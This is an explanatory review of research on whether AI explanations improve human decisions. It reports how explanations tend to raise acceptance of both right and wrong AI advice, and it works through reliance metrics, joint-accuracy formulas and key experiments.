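# Explanations That Raise Acceptance of AI Advice Whether It Is Right or Wrong

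## How acceptance of AI advice is measured

An AI system that advises people often gives a reason for its recommendation, which researchers call an explanation. A program that labels a hotel review as fake may highlight the words that weighed most in its calculation, and a chatbot that calls a used car overpriced may add two sentences about the mileage. Researchers have run many experiments to find out whether explanations help people decide better. A recurring result is that people who see an explanation agree with the AI more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show this pattern in a large experiment on final decisions. The extra agreement does not necessarily make the person and the AI more accurate together. Whether it does depends on a few quantities that experimenters have to count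 separately.

### The standard experiment

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the term AI-advised decision making for a setting in which an AI recommends an answer for a single case, sometimes with an explanation, and a person who can also look at the case gives the final answer. Experimenters isolate the effect of the explanation by randomly assigning participants to see the same recommendation either alone or with its explanation.

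Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran a typical recent experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw the photographs, technical details and asking price for 16 listings and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. The researchers had generated a recommendation for every listing with the language model GPT-5.1. One group of 60 saw only the recommendation, and another 60 also read a short written argument for it. The remaining two groups also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, one group with written arguments and one without. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

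Experimenters often fix the error rate in this way, because a very accurate AI would make too few mistakes to study. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a program that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. The raw number of bad decisions in such an experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the number in ordinary use.

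Explanations in this research can highlight the words or other features that most influenced the recommendation, show similar cases with known answers, or give written arguments. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words in beer and book reviews, but wrote out arguments for logic questions from a law school admission test, where highlighting could not easily show why one statement contradicts another.

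Designers hoped that explanations would expose errors, because a person given a reason that made no sense would become suspicious and look again. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a blemish outside the lung, which ought to worry any doctor. An explanation that worked this way would raise acceptance of right advice and lower acceptance of wrong advice, so an experiment has to measure acceptance of each separately.

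### What the terms mean

A participant accepts, or agrees with, an AI recommendation when their final answer matches it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation. Recovery is giving the correct answer despite a wrong recommendation. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Complementary performance occurs when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

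When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation automatically recovers by choosing the right one. With more options, they can still choose another wrong answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, so they accept every correct recommendation and reject every wrong one. Working alone, Avery gets 80% of images right and Blake gets 50%. With the AI, they get 82% and 55%. Their reliance is equally appropriate, but Avery recovers from wrong recommendations much more often.

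Overreliance rates also need care because authors use different denominators. Car buyers who saw no explanation accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of all judgements, or about 56% of the judgements where the advice was wrong. Both are legitimate overreliance rates. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as a person's overall tendency to accept a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. Other authors reserve the term for accepting wrong advice when doing so was unreasonable given what the person knew at the time.

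Complementary performance can result from luck. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a person who cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 7 out of 10 recommendations at random from an AI that is right on 7 of the 10. That person would still beat the AI about 18% of the time.

### Recording an answer before the advice

Agreement is an imperfect measure of influence. Somebody who already thinks a car is overpriced, and then learns that the AI has reached the same verdict, will probably agree with it whatever the explanation. For this reason Schemmer and colleagues asked for an answer before the advice and another after it, a procedure they took from psychological research on human advisers. They set aside the cases in which the AI's recommendation matched the first answer and computed two ratios from the rest:

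- Where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the AI's answer?
- Where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, how often did the person stick to the first answer?

In their experiment, 199 participants judged hotel reviews. Highlighted words raised switching to correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The share who kept a correct first answer fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two ratios can also move in opposite directions more clearly. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included similar cases with other kinds. Participants who saw similar cases switched to correct advice more often than those who saw only features, but resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation.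 The size of both effects is very uncertain, with ranges from about 1% or less up to 33% for switching and up to 25% for resistance.

This two-answer design is now the most common, at least in studies that measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 recorded an answer before showing the advice, while 4 showed the case and advice together (some did both). The proportion that record a first answer is probably lower in the wider literature, because several of the usual measures of appropriate reliance require one.

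Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in many real jobs see the advice together with the case, and that a person who has just committed to an answer may cling to it. They reanalysed an image-sorting experiment in which asking for a first answer reduced both agreement with the AI and final accuracy. Bansal and colleagues showed the advice first, but conceded that this made independent reasoning almost impossible for their participants. Acceptance rates from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

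A study that does not record participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice can still measure the effect of an explanation fairly. Random assignment gives the groups with and without the explanation roughly the same mix of prior opinions, so a sizeable difference in how often they agree with the advice comes from the explanation. However, researchers cannot identify which participants changed their minds.

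### Behaviour and stated trust

None of these measures records how participants feel about the AI. Acceptance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues describe a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

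Trust predicts behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in the AI on a questionnaire also followed its advice more often. The correlation was moderate, at 0.425, which means trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement.

Trust questionnaires can miss changes in how often people accept advice. In the hotel-review experiment, switching to correct advice rose by nine percentage points with highlights, but average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them. This may partly be because participants rated the AI once, at the end, but decided whether to take its advice on each review. Raees and Papangelis argue more generally that a person can give a high rating to a system that merely agrees with them, and that the rating does not show whether the person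 can spot the system's mistakes.

### Joint accuracy

There are only two routes to a correct final answer. Either the AI is right and the person agrees, or the AI is wrong and the person recovers. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then

joint accuracy = *a* × (agreement when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (recovery when it is wrong).

Schoeffer and colleagues use the same sum for decisions with two options, expressing both parts as shares of all cases. The sum also works for more than two options, as long as the last term counts only correct answers, not all rejections. Avery's 82%, for example, is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80%.

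Suppose a hypothetical AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, each with two options. Without an explanation, people accept 80% of the right recommendations and reject 50% of the wrong ones. They get 56 of the 70 cases with right advice correct and 15 of the 30 with wrong advice, for a joint accuracy of 71.0%. If an explanation raises acceptance of right advice to 88% and lowers rejection of wrong advice to 35%, those counts become 61.6 and 10.5, and joint accuracy rises to 72.1%.

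The explanation raises accuracy by 1.1 points, but it also changes which mistakes people make. Wrong final answers after right advice fall from 14.0 to 8.4 per 100 cases, while wrong final answers after wrong advice rise from 15.0 to 19.5, an increase of 30%. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss this change and might call the explanation harmless or mildly useful. If all mistakes are equally serious, the explanation is still a small improvement. But it prevents 5.6 rejections of right advice for every 4.5 acceptances of wrong advice it adds, so it becomes harmful once accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.24 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is easy to imagine in medicine, for example when a doctor who would have found a cancer alone misses it because the AI did.

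The table adds two more invented explanations to the example. One produces the same joint accuracy and the other the same total agreement.

| Condition | Agreement when AI is right | Recovery when AI is wrong | Total agreement | Joint accuracy | Wrong answers after wrong advice, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation in the example | 88% | 35% | 81.1% | 72.1% | 19.5 |
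| Explanation that only helps recovery | 80% | 53.7% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 13.9 |
| Explanation that only raises agreement with right advice | 94.4% | 50% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 15.0 |

The explanation in the example scores the same on accuracy as one that helps people catch errors, and the same on total agreement as one that raises joint accuracy by ten points. Schoeffer and colleagues show that total agreement can reveal little about final accuracy. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven the person accepts.

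The identity also gives the effect of pure persuasion. If an explanation in a two-option task raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same *d* points, joint accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a uniform rise of ten points adds four points of accuracy, even though people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. The same rise adds nothing if the AI is right half the time and lowers accuracy if it is right less often.

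The used-car experiment came close to this uniform case. Adding a written argument to the plain recommendation raised joint accuracy from 61.8% to 63.9%. Acceptances of right advice rose from 50.8 to 53.9 per 100 judgements, and acceptances of wrong advice from 14.1 to 15.0. When Mishra and colleagues pooled all four groups, explanations raised agreement with right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which was statistically significant. Recovery fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not. Only a quarter of the 3,840 judgements involved wrong advice, so the data are consistent with anything from a considerable fall in recovery to a modest rise.

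Mishra and colleagues use the potentially misleading term "appropriate reliance" for the share of final answers that were correct. Explanations raised this share, but the researchers warn that the increase does not show that participants got better at recognizing bad advice. Even the best of the four groups scored 66.9%, well below the AI's 75%, so participants would have judged more listings correctly by accepting every recommendation.

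## Why early gains reflected deference to more accurate models

Up to about 2020, many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. People became more accurate at medical diagnosis, predicting loan defaults, answering trivia questions and several other tasks when they had help from an AI that explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues re-examined these experiments and found that, in every case with reported figures, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together.

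| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2019) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2020) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Guessing whether income exceeds $50,000 | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting loan defaults | Rescaled Brier score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |
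| Predicting low blood oxygen | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating apartment prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The Brier score measures the quality of probability forecasts and is rescaled here so that unaided people score 0 and the AI scores 1. AUC is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the problem than to a random patient who did not. An eighth study, on quiz questions, did not report the AI's exact accuracy, only that it outperformed top trivia players.

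Some of the margins are small, especially for meals and income. But when a paper had several experiments, Bansal and colleagues picked the one in which people and the AI were closest in skill, which should have given the teams their best chance. They found one possible exception, Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 study of book recommendations, in which people with explanations probably beat the AI. The study did not compare the explanations with anything simpler, such as showing only the title.

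The AIs were so much more accurate than people partly because of how researchers chose their tasks. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) points out that people need little help with tasks they already do well, such as recognizing objects. Researchers therefore tested explanations on problems that people find hard and where software can find patterns they miss. As a result, anything that persuaded people to copy the AI more often would also make them more accurate.

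### A model of blind adoption

Suppose a person working alone is right with probability *h*, and the AI is right with probability *a*. The person adopts the AI's answer with probability *r*, whether or not it is correct, and otherwise gives their own. Then

team accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h* = *h* + *r* × (*a* − *h*).

If the AI is more accurate than the person, team accuracy rises steadily with *r*, reaching its maximum, *a*, when the person adopts every answer. The table shows this pattern, which can occur even if the person can't tell good advice from bad.

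The probability *r* is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, so it is lower than the overall rate of agreement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as this conditional probability.

Rearranging the formula gives *r* = (team accuracy − *h*) / (*a* − *h*). For the 2019 study of hotel reviews, *r* is (74.6 − 51.1) / (87.0 − 51.1), or about 0.65. For the income study, it is (73 − 65) / (75 − 65), or 0.80. These results would be expected if people adopted the AI's answer about two-thirds of the time in the hotel study and four-fifths of the time in the income study, regardless of whether it was right.

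Blind adoption can raise acceptance of wrong advice faster than acceptance of right advice. On a task with two options, a person who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, already agrees with 80% of the AI's right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones. As *r* increases, their acceptance of wrong advice therefore rises four times as fast as their acceptance of right advice. If they are only guessing, as people nearly were with the hotel reviews, both rise at the same rate.

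The model assumes that adoption is independent of who is right. Dropping this assumption adds one term:

team accuracy = *h* + *r* × (*a* − *h*) + *c*.

Here *c* is the covariance between adopting the AI's answer and the AI's advantage on that case. The advantage is 1 if only the AI is right, −1 if only the person is right, and 0 otherwise. *c* measures discernment and is positive when people tend to defer to the AI in the cases where they should. A team can outperform a more accurate AI only if *c* is greater than (1 − *r*) × (*a* − *h*).

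A good fit to the simple model does not prove blind deference, because average accuracy cannot separate *r* from *c*. The 74.6% accuracy on hotel reviews is consistent with either an *r* of 0.65 and no discernment or an *r* of 0.50 and discernment worth about 5.5 percentage points. Any team accuracy between the person's and the AI's gives an *r* between 0 and 1, so the simple model fits all such data.

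The study of meals shows how misleading a fit can be. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to look at photographs of 24 meals and judge whether the share of fat was above a given level. The figures in the table imply an *r* of 0.97. If people had blindly adopted 97% of the AI's answers, they would have recovered from less than 4% of its mistakes. They recovered from 63% when the explanation showed similar meals, and from 48% when it listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. But they also rejected about a fifth of the correct recommendations, which happened to offset nearly all the accuracy they gained by correcting the AI's mistakes, so they ended up almost exactly as accurate as the AI.

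### What explanations added to the recommendation

The table compares people who had an AI with people who had none, so it mixes the effects of the recommendation and the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) calls it still unclear whether explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction itself, and tests this by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages. Several of the early experiments included a group that saw only the recommendation, which allows a similar comparison.

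In the study of meals, people who saw only the AI's recommendation were right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for those who also saw an explanation. The difference was statistically significant, although only 19 people were in the group without explanations. Buçinca and colleagues report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, but only for the two kinds of explanation, so it is uncertain whether the six-point gain came from better detection of errors, more acceptance, or both.

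*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the first hotel-review study in the table. Lai and Tan used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 800 fake ones that paid workers wrote about imagined stays, and trained a simple classifier on most of them. They then hired 80 online workers per group, each of whom judged 20 of the remaining reviews. The last column below gives the value of *r* at which the blind-adoption model reproduces each result.

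| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | 0 |
| Recommendation | 61.9% | 0.30 |
| Recommendation and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 0.52 |
| Recommendation and important words highlighted in shades of blue | 72.5% | 0.60 |
| Recommendation and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 0.65 |

Showing similar reviews thus added 7.8 points to the bare recommendation, and highlighting words added 10.6. But the 74.6% that Bansal and colleagues list for this study comes from people who saw only the recommendation and a sentence about the AI's accuracy, with no explanation. That sentence was the same for every review, so people could not use it to tell which reviews the AI got wrong, yet it helped at least as much as the best explanation.

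Lai and Tan also falsely told some participants that the AI was right only 50% of the time. These participants were still significantly more accurate than those told nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers added that this meant 5 times out of 10, agreement with the AI fell by about 10% and accuracy by about 7%. Participants did worse once they understood the false warning because the AI was in fact much better than they were. Highlighting random words also raised agreement with the AI.

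Participants who saw real highlights agreed with 78.7% of all recommendations. Combined with their accuracy of 72.5% and the AI's 87%, this implies that they accepted about 79% of right recommendations and 74% of wrong ones. Blind adopters with an *r* of 0.60 would have accepted about 80% and 79%, so the participants showed only a little discernment. Lai and Tan found that people accepted right recommendations more often than wrong ones in all five groups that saw a recommendation, and the difference was statistically significant in two.

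If the highlights had taught people how to recognize a fake, they should also have helped without the AI's verdict. Lai and Tan tested this and found that highlights alone helped only slightly. One reason may be that the patterns are hard to interpret. For example, Lai and colleagues note that the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted has no obvious way of knowing this.

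Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that it left almost no room for people to improve on the AI. They calculated that an ideal decision-maker who optimally combined people's own judgements with the AI's recommendations would do only marginally better than one who always followed the AI. People who read the AI's true accuracy deferred to it about as appropriately overall as those who saw highlights, but chose somewhat better cases in which to do so, a sign that participants had some ability to judge when to defer.

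### When the AI was only slightly better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had already noticed that Lai and Tan's AI was much better at the task than the participants, so they designed an experiment in which the two were more evenly matched. Each participant saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000. For each fact, participants also saw the proportion of people sharing that characteristic who earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's, and choosing between the two.

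The AI was right on 84% of ordinary cases, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately included more cases where its confidence was low, which lowered its accuracy to 75%. Nine participants saw a chart of how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. They were compared with nine who saw only the prediction and nine who saw it with a confidence score.

The charts had no detectable effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer (p = 0.66). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.457) and, if anything, was lower with explanations. Bansal and colleagues describe the AI as slightly better than the best team in this study, so their figure of 73% may not come from the group that saw explanations.

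With only nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. But the blind-adoption model would predict the contrast with the hotel reviews. Zhang and colleagues observe that Lai and Tan's explanations raised acceptance whether or not the AI was right, and argue that this improved accuracy only because the AI was so much more accurate than the people. An increase of 0.1 in *r* raises accuracy by 3.6 points if the AI leads by 36 points, as it did with hotel reviews. In the income task, the same increase raises accuracy by one point, which an experiment of this size could not detect.

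In the income task, showing confidence scores led people to switch to the AI's answer more often when it was confident, but their final accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same cases difficult, so participants had little to contribute when the AI was unsure. Bansal and colleagues later used an AI whose accuracy was closer to that of people, to leave more room for improvement.

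The apartment study had far more participants and also found no benefit from explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for. Most saw a program's estimate, and some also saw the formula behind it. On ordinary apartments, seeing the estimate made people more accurate, but seeing the formula did not help, and those who saw the longer of two formulas did somewhat worse. They would all have done better on average by copying the estimate.

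The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, for which the program's estimate was much too high. This time people without the program were the most accurate, and those who could see its formula were the least accurate. Deference helps only when the AI is better than the person, and a program that is better on average can still be worse on unusual cases.

### When a person has to decide

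Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would use a human-AI team only if it did better than the person or the AI alone. One could reply that letting the AI decide is often not an option. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. The court held that COMPAS scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence is. Lai and Tan also argue that governments should not have the authority to block information automatically, even if software is good at detecting falsehoods.

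If a person must make the decision, explanations should be compared with giving that person a bare recommendation. By this standard, the highlights in the hotel-review study clearly helped, reducing wrong answers from 38.1 to 27.5 per 100, or by more than a quarter. People affected by these decisions would be better off with the highlights, even though the AI alone would have made only 13 mistakes per 100.

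However, this benefit depends on the AI remaining more accurate than people outside the laboratory. Lai and Tan trained their classifier on reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago, and they warn against expecting the same accuracy on deception in general. If it were less accurate than its users on new material, their willingness to adopt its answers would make their judgments less accurate.

The reason for having a person decide also matters. If the person is there to be accountable for the outcome, better decisions may be enough. But if they are there to catch the AI's mistakes, an explanation that makes them accept more wrong advice undermines that purpose, even if overall accuracy goes up. Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations could simply soothe doctors into agreeing with the computer.

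Lai and Tan saw explanations as a compromise, arguing that highlights influence people less forcefully than a statement of the AI's accuracy and so may leave them more control. But people followed the AI about equally often with either one, so there is little evidence that they exercised more control with the highlights. If the aim is only to get people to defer to a better model, a sentence about its accuracy works about as well and is much easier to produce.

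## The experiment that matched human and AI accuracy

Bansal and colleagues deliberately used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants, so deferring to it would gain people little. To make much difference, an explanation would have to help participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The researchers also compared explanations with a simpler aid, a number showing how confident the AI was.

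### Tasks, participants and pay

Some participants decided whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative, and others did the same for 50 Amazon book reviews. The rest answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question had four options and took about a minute, compared with about 17 seconds for a review.

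The researchers first tested 150 other people, who worked without help and were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers then picked reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of each set, with eight mistakes, and left out any whose sentiment was unclear. On the LSAT questions the AI was right 65% of the time, with seven mistakes. For each task the AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with further training for that task.

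All 1,626 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 566 judged beer reviews, 552 judged book reviews and 508 answered LSAT questions. Before starting, they had to get four of six practice reviews or two practice LSAT questions right. Bansal and colleagues write that only 35% of the 508 LSAT workers passed and finished, which would leave fewer than 180 people. But they also write that each of the five LSAT groups had 100 members, so the 508 are probably the people who remained after screening.

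Everyone received $0.50 for taking part and $0.25 for completing a survey. People who judged reviews also earned 5 cents per correct answer, with a bonus of $0.50 for accuracy above 90% or $1.00 above 95%. Someone who copied the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. People who answered LSAT questions earned 30 cents per correct answer, with bonuses of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%. These bonuses did less to discourage copying, because someone who copied the AI would score 65% and earn the $2 bonus.

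After every item, participants learned whether they had answered correctly, so they could notice when the AI tended to be wrong. All the groups on a task saw the items in the same order.

### What each group saw

| Group | What participants saw with the review or question | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | All |
| Confidence | The AI's recommendation and its confidence | All |
| Top answer | The same, with a reason for the recommended answer | All |
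| Top two | The same, with reasons for the recommended answer and the runner-up | All |
| Adaptive | One reason when the AI was confident, two when it was not | All |
| Adaptive, expert-written | The same as adaptive, with reasons that a person chose | Reviews only |

Participants knew the AI as Marvin. It appeared above the button for the answer it recommended, with its confidence below. On reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words, which the researchers found with LIME, a common method for estimating how much each part of a text influenced a program's output. Each highlighted word had the color of the button for the verdict it supported, positive or negative.

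In one example from the expert-written version, Marvin wrongly recommended "positive" for a book review, with 62.7% confidence. The interface highlighted the most positive sentence. Because confidence was low, it also highlighted the most negative sentence as a counter-argument.

The "expert" was one of the paper's authors, who picked a short, convincing phrase for each side of every review. Bansal and colleagues found no program that could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so a person wrote them all. The preparation book explained why each correct answer was right, and an author shortened each explanation to at most two sentences. The book gave no reasons for the wrong answers, so the author made up a supporting argument for each in the same tone and at the same length. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* later reused these arguments.

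### Total accuracy

Unaided participants labelled 82% of the beer reviews correctly, somewhat fewer than in the preliminary measurement. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, above the AI's own 84%. On every task, every group with an AI was more accurate than both unaided people and the AI alone. The confidence group's relative gain over unaided people was 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT.

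Deference can explain only a small part of the beer result. A person with 82% accuracy who started copying every recommendation would gain two points, but the confidence group gained seven. If that group's own judgement was no better than the unaided group's, at least five of those points came from discernment, the term *c* in the fuller version of the model.

The confidence score probably helped, because on each set of reviews the AI was right in 24 of the 25 cases where it was more confident and only 18 of the 25 where it was less confident. But every group that saw a recommendation also saw a score, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of participants' own reading.

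Explanations added nothing detectable. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's highlights for the top answer were right 88% of the time, against 89% with confidence alone. None of the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues tested came near statistical significance, as their p-values show:

| Comparison of total accuracy | Beer | Books | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer and confidence alone | .24 | .22 | .64 |
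| Top answer and top two | .40 | .42 | .68 |
| Adaptive and confidence alone | .31 | .28 | .87 |
| Expert-written adaptive and AI-generated adaptive | .19 | .43 | – |

This experiment had nearly 100 people in each group, so it is better evidence against a benefit than the income experiment of Zhang and colleagues, which had nine. The spread of scores on beer reviews implies that the effect of explaining the top answer was between a loss of about 2.5 points of accuracy and a gain of about half a point.

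Participants nevertheless rated the AI's help useful more often when experts had written the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those with expert-written adaptive highlights did so, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on books and 63% and 45% on the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because they had not preregistered any hypotheses about ratings.

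### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

On the beer review and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

The benefit and the harm could cancel out even if the harm was much larger, because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. It was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a one-point rise in acceptance of right advice made up for a fall of about five points in recovery from wrong advice. On the LSAT, with 13 right and 7 wrong recommendations, the same rise made up for a fall of nearly two points.

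This pattern would appear if people deferred to the AI more without getting better at telling when it was right. Under the blind-adoption model, the ratio is about 4.6 to one for people who are right 82% of the time on their own. That ratio would leave total accuracy on the beer reviews almost unchanged.

However, Bansal and colleagues only plotted the results for right and wrong recommendations and reported no significance test for the difference. The paper's best-known finding, that explanations raise acceptance whether or not the AI is right, therefore has weaker statistical support than its finding that explanations did not improve accuracy. Some support comes from a pilot with 150 people and a simpler AI, in which highlights on beer reviews also helped slightly when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. In the LSAT task, the lower accuracy after wrong advice may not all be overreliance,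 because each question had four options and people could reject the AI's answer but still choose another wrong one.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT answers and also found no significant improvement from explanations. As with the hotel reviews, they compared participants with an ideal decision-maker, and they divided the participants' shortfall into two parts. They measured the first part, the loss from following the AI too often, by making the ideal decision-maker follow it exactly as often as participants did. This loss was very small, even though participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal. Nearly all the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

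An explanation that only made people more suspicious of the AI in general would therefore have gained them little, because they needed help with particular questions. However, Guo and colleagues warn that their measure can be inaccurate if people anchor on the AI's answer, which was a real risk here because participants saw the advice first.

### The exception on book reviews

The result was the opposite for book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its top answer were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence.

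Bansal and colleagues suggest that this happened because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that most people got right on their own. After seeing it make obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to rely on it less, however convincing its highlights were. Participants' survey responses fit this account. On books, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer and 11% on the LSAT. One book reader stopped taking its advice into account after getting two answers wrong, while a beer reader made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time.

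This explains why people would rely less on the AI for books than for beer, but it does not fully explain the 5%. The group with confidence alone saw the same mistakes in the same order and got the same feedback, so it had the same chance to grow suspicious. If the difference is real, the highlights must have contributed to it. Perhaps they made the mistakes more obvious by showing that the AI had picked out the wrong phrase. One participant wrote that "Marvin focuses on the wrong points at times" and became more cautious as a result.

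The account is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, where Bansal and colleagues write that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors much more on books than on the other tasks. They use this overlap to explain why the AI's help raised accuracy so little on books. But if the AI mostly failed on reviews that people found easy, the overlap should have been small.

The difference may be due to chance. With about 95 people per group and eight mistakes each, a gap in recovery between two groups has a standard error of at least two points, and more if people differ in skill. A five-point gap would be near the edge of statistical significance, before correcting for the number of comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also mention that other differences between the tasks could have affected the results.

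### Adaptive explanations

The idea for adaptive explanations came from the pilot. When the AI was wrong, highlighting evidence for both sides did less harm than highlighting one side, presumably because it reminded people to consider the alternative, but one-sided highlights worked better when the AI was right. Bansal and colleagues tried to get both advantages by showing the second side only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. For reviews, they set the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so participants saw two-sided highlights on 25 reviews and one-sided highlights on the other 25.

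As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure and they saw reasons for both answers. On beer reviews, adaptive highlights also beat one-sided highlights when the AI was wrong and two-sided highlights when it was right. The effects were smaller on the other tasks. But total accuracy did not improve. Bansal and colleagues again only plotted the changes in agreement.

They offer two reasons for the lack of improvement. When the AI was confident, participants had to spot the rare cases in which it was wrong, and one-sided explanations didn't help them do so. When the AI was unsure, participants had to find the right answer themselves after rejecting its advice.

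For reviews, the low-confidence cases matter more. The AI made only one confident mistake in each set of 50, so catching it would have added at most two points of accuracy. The 25 uncertain reviews included the other seven mistakes, but the AI was right on the remaining 18, or 72%. If two-sided highlights lower agreement by ten points on all 25, a participant rejects an average of 0.7 more wrong recommendations and 1.8 more right ones, and loses about two points of accuracy overall. For accuracy to improve, agreement with wrong recommendations would have to fall more than 2.6 times as much as agreement with right ones.

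Adaptive explanations also gave people little new information about when to be careful, because the AI's confidence was already on the screen. The second explanation added a counter-argument. About a quarter of the participants who mentioned using the confidence score said they tended to distrust the AI below a cut-off of their own. These cut-offs averaged 83% on beer, 89% on books and 90% on the LSAT, close to the thresholds the researchers had chosen for reviews.

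Other research on two-sided explanations has had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims using explanations from ChatGPT. Seeing arguments for both sides made them more accurate than seeing a one-sided explanation when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Two-sided explanations were not significantly better than retrieved evidence alone. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people overrelied on the AI about as much with explanations that contrasted two answers as with one-sided ones.

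Explanations that adapt to the user's trust have worked better. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, answered again, and then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. After a rating below 5, the next recommendation came with an argument in its favor, and after a rating above 8, it came with reasons it might be wrong.

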